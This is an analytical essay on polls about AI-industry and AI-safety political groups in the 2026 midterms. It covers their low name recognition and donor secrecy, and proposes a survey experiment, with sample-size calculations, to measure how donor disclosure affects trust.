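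AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* reports that 81 percent of voters in toss-up House districts supported regulatory guardrails and 8 percent preferred no regulation. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbies for such rules, said the message from voters was "clear". The poll shows support for the policy, but a voter can want AI rules and still be suspicious of whoever pays for the campaign to get them.

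### Groups that few people have heard of

The Politico Poll asked 2,035 adults in April 2026 about the groups themselves. Public First, a firm with no connection to Public First Action, did the fieldwork. According to Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026), which reproduces Politico's article, 9 percent had heard of Leading the Future and 3 percent had heard of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's committee. By comparison, 48 percent had heard of the National Rifle Association and 36 percent had heard of Planned Parenthood Action Fund. Leading the Future was then eight months old and had raised more than $75 million. Asked who was spending the most on the midterms, 29 percent incorrectly chose the oil and gas industry, more than chose any other group.

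The article gives no figure for Public First Action. The group was probably no better known in April than its rival, since it started later and had spent less, but that is a guess. Even the 9 percent may be too high, because some people claim to know a name that only sounds plausible, as they did with effective altruism.

Low recognition makes it almost impossible for a national poll to detect a loss of trust. Suppose that 9 percent of the public know a group, that a third of them learn it hides its donors, and that these people lower their rating of it by a severe 20 points on a 100-point scale. The average rating across the whole public drops by only 0.6 points (0.09 × 1/3 × 20 = 0.6). If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a pollster would have to question about 27,000 people before the news and another 27,000 afterwards to have a good chance of detecting the drop. Following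 up only the people who know the group would not help much, because in a poll the size of Politico's they would number about 180, and percentages based on so few people have a margin of error of around seven points.

Being unknown protects a group from bad news about itself, but if most voters have never heard of Public First Action, an opponent's advertisement about its secret donors could be the first thing they learn about it. Opponents seem to have had little reason to pay for one so far, perhaps because AI has been a low priority for voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported on a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organisation that Alex Bores had launched. Half of the voters said AI was moving too fast, yet they ranked it last among 13 issues they cared about.

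A regular survey could at least show whether more people come to recognize the campaign groups. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes the National AI Opinion Monitor, which has collected three waves of national data since October 2024 on how people use AI, how much they trust it and how they want governments to regulate it. If researchers used each wave to ask about a few campaign groups on both sides, they could tell whether a scandal had reached the public.

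### What voters say about AI money

Politico's pollsters also asked people to choose between pairs of hypothetical candidates. Respondents were much less likely to choose a candidate backed by a group that wanted looser AI rules than one backed by a group that wanted stricter rules for AI and technology companies. The description stated each group's purpose but not its donors, so the result is better evidence of people's policy preferences than of whom they trust. It does suggest that Public First Action's committees, which left AI out of their advertisements, might have benefited from revealing their purpose, though the poll didn't test the effect of revealing their donors.

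Jim Renacci, a former Republican congressman from Ohio, told Politico that until voters find out where money comes from, "a lot of people don't judge it". Guardrails Action, an AI accountability group, tried to find out how voters react once they know. The group belongs to Guardrails Alliance, a committee that opposes AI spending in elections. It polled more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, which have close Senate races. Landymore (2026), in *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections*, reported that three quarters of them would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC. A quarter said they would switch parties to support a candidate who took a strong stand against AI companies and data centres.

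The three-quarters figure is a poor guide to behaviour. Asking people whether dubious money would put them off invites a yes, and the voters had nothing else to weigh against it. In Abby Wood's conjoint experiment, where participants did have other things to weigh, candidates who discouraged support from groups with anonymous donors had an advantage of only 6 points. Charles Blaettler, Guardrails Alliance's political director, made the more useful claim that AI super PACs were "more toxic with voters than Wall Street, cryptocurrency or AIPAC". Voters were presumably equally inclined to say they disapproved of all four, whatever their real views, so the ranking is more believable than the level of disapproval.

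For risk advocates, the label in the poll question matters most. Jobs and Democracy, which wants more safeguards and has Anthropic employees among its donors, is an AI super PAC, as is Think Big. Voters who dislike "AI money" may not ask which side it supports. If so, a safety group could lose trust by disclosing that an AI company's staff are among its donors. Guardrails Action's poll cannot show whether people would make an exception for money from people who want regulation. The poll for Bores's organisation has the same ambiguity. Voters of both parties agreed that the public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI, but several of the largest donors to AI safety work are technology billionaires.

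### An experiment that would answer the question

Researchers could test how donor disclosure affects trust in an AI safety group by showing people three versions of one warning. A randomly chosen third of the participants would read nothing about the group's money, another third would read the names of its largest donors, and the rest would read that it does not disclose its donors. Everyone would then rate how honest and how competent the group seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. Comparing the undisclosed version with the one that doesn't mention money would measure how much trust the group loses when people notice its secrecy. Comparing the undisclosed version with the one that names donors would show whether publishing the list would have been better for the group.

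Because so few people recognise the real groups, researchers could invent one without losing much realism, and could vary its donors without misleading anyone about a real organisation. The choice of donors would matter a great deal. One version should include an AI company, since Anthropic is Public First Action's best-known donor, and another should list people with no connection to the industry. The researchers should also run the same test on an invented group that wants lighter regulation, to learn whether secrecy hurts risk advocates in particular or any group that hides its donors.

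The number of participants depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. For ratings on a scale, the usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d²

where SD is the standard deviation of the ratings and d is the difference to detect. The figure 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference. With a standard deviation of 25 points and a fall of 5 points, n = 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 25 = 392, or about 390 people in each group and nearly 1,200 in all.

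Many polls instead ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether people trust the group. Detecting a fall from 50 to 45 percent takes 7.84 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² = 1,560 people in each comparison group. That is four times as many, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish someone who trusts the group slightly from someone who trusts it completely.

| Fall to detect | People per group, 0–100 rating | People per group, yes or no (from 50%) |
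|---|---|---|
| 10 points | about 100 | about 380 |
| 5 points | about 390 | about 1,560 |
| 2 points | about 2,450 | about 9,800 |

Expecting a five-point difference may be too optimistic. In Wood's first experiment, a poor grade for anonymous support lowered a candidate's trustworthiness by 3.9 points. To detect a loss of that size, with the same spread of ratings, the researchers would need about 650 people in each group. Testing all three pairs of versions also raises the risk of a false positive, and the usual correction increases the required sample by about a third. Some participants will skim past the sentence about donors, as viewers seem to have done with the disclaimer that USA Forward did not name its donors. The researchers should recruit extra participants to allow for this and ask afterwards what people remember.

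With 390 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two versions is about 3.5 points, so a measured difference near zero would rule out a large loss of trust among people who know about the secrecy. The researchers could question the same people again a few weeks later to see whether any loss lasts.

Researchers could add the test to an omnibus survey, which combines short sets of questions from many teams. Verasight's *MPSA 2026 Omnibus Survey* (2026) included more than a hundred such sets in May, one of them headed "Say in AI Regulation". An AI campaign group could also pay for the test, but readers would then have to trust a sponsor with an interest in the answer. It would therefore help if researchers from both sides agreed on the wording and published the design before collecting any data.

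The test is much harder to run on the people most likely to learn about a group's donors. Fewer than 1,200 congressional aides work on AI, and few of them answer surveys. With 60 aides in each arm, and ratings that varied as much as the public's, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. To find a smaller loss of trust among aides, reporters or partner organisations, researchers would have to interview them individually or watch whether they kept working with the group.
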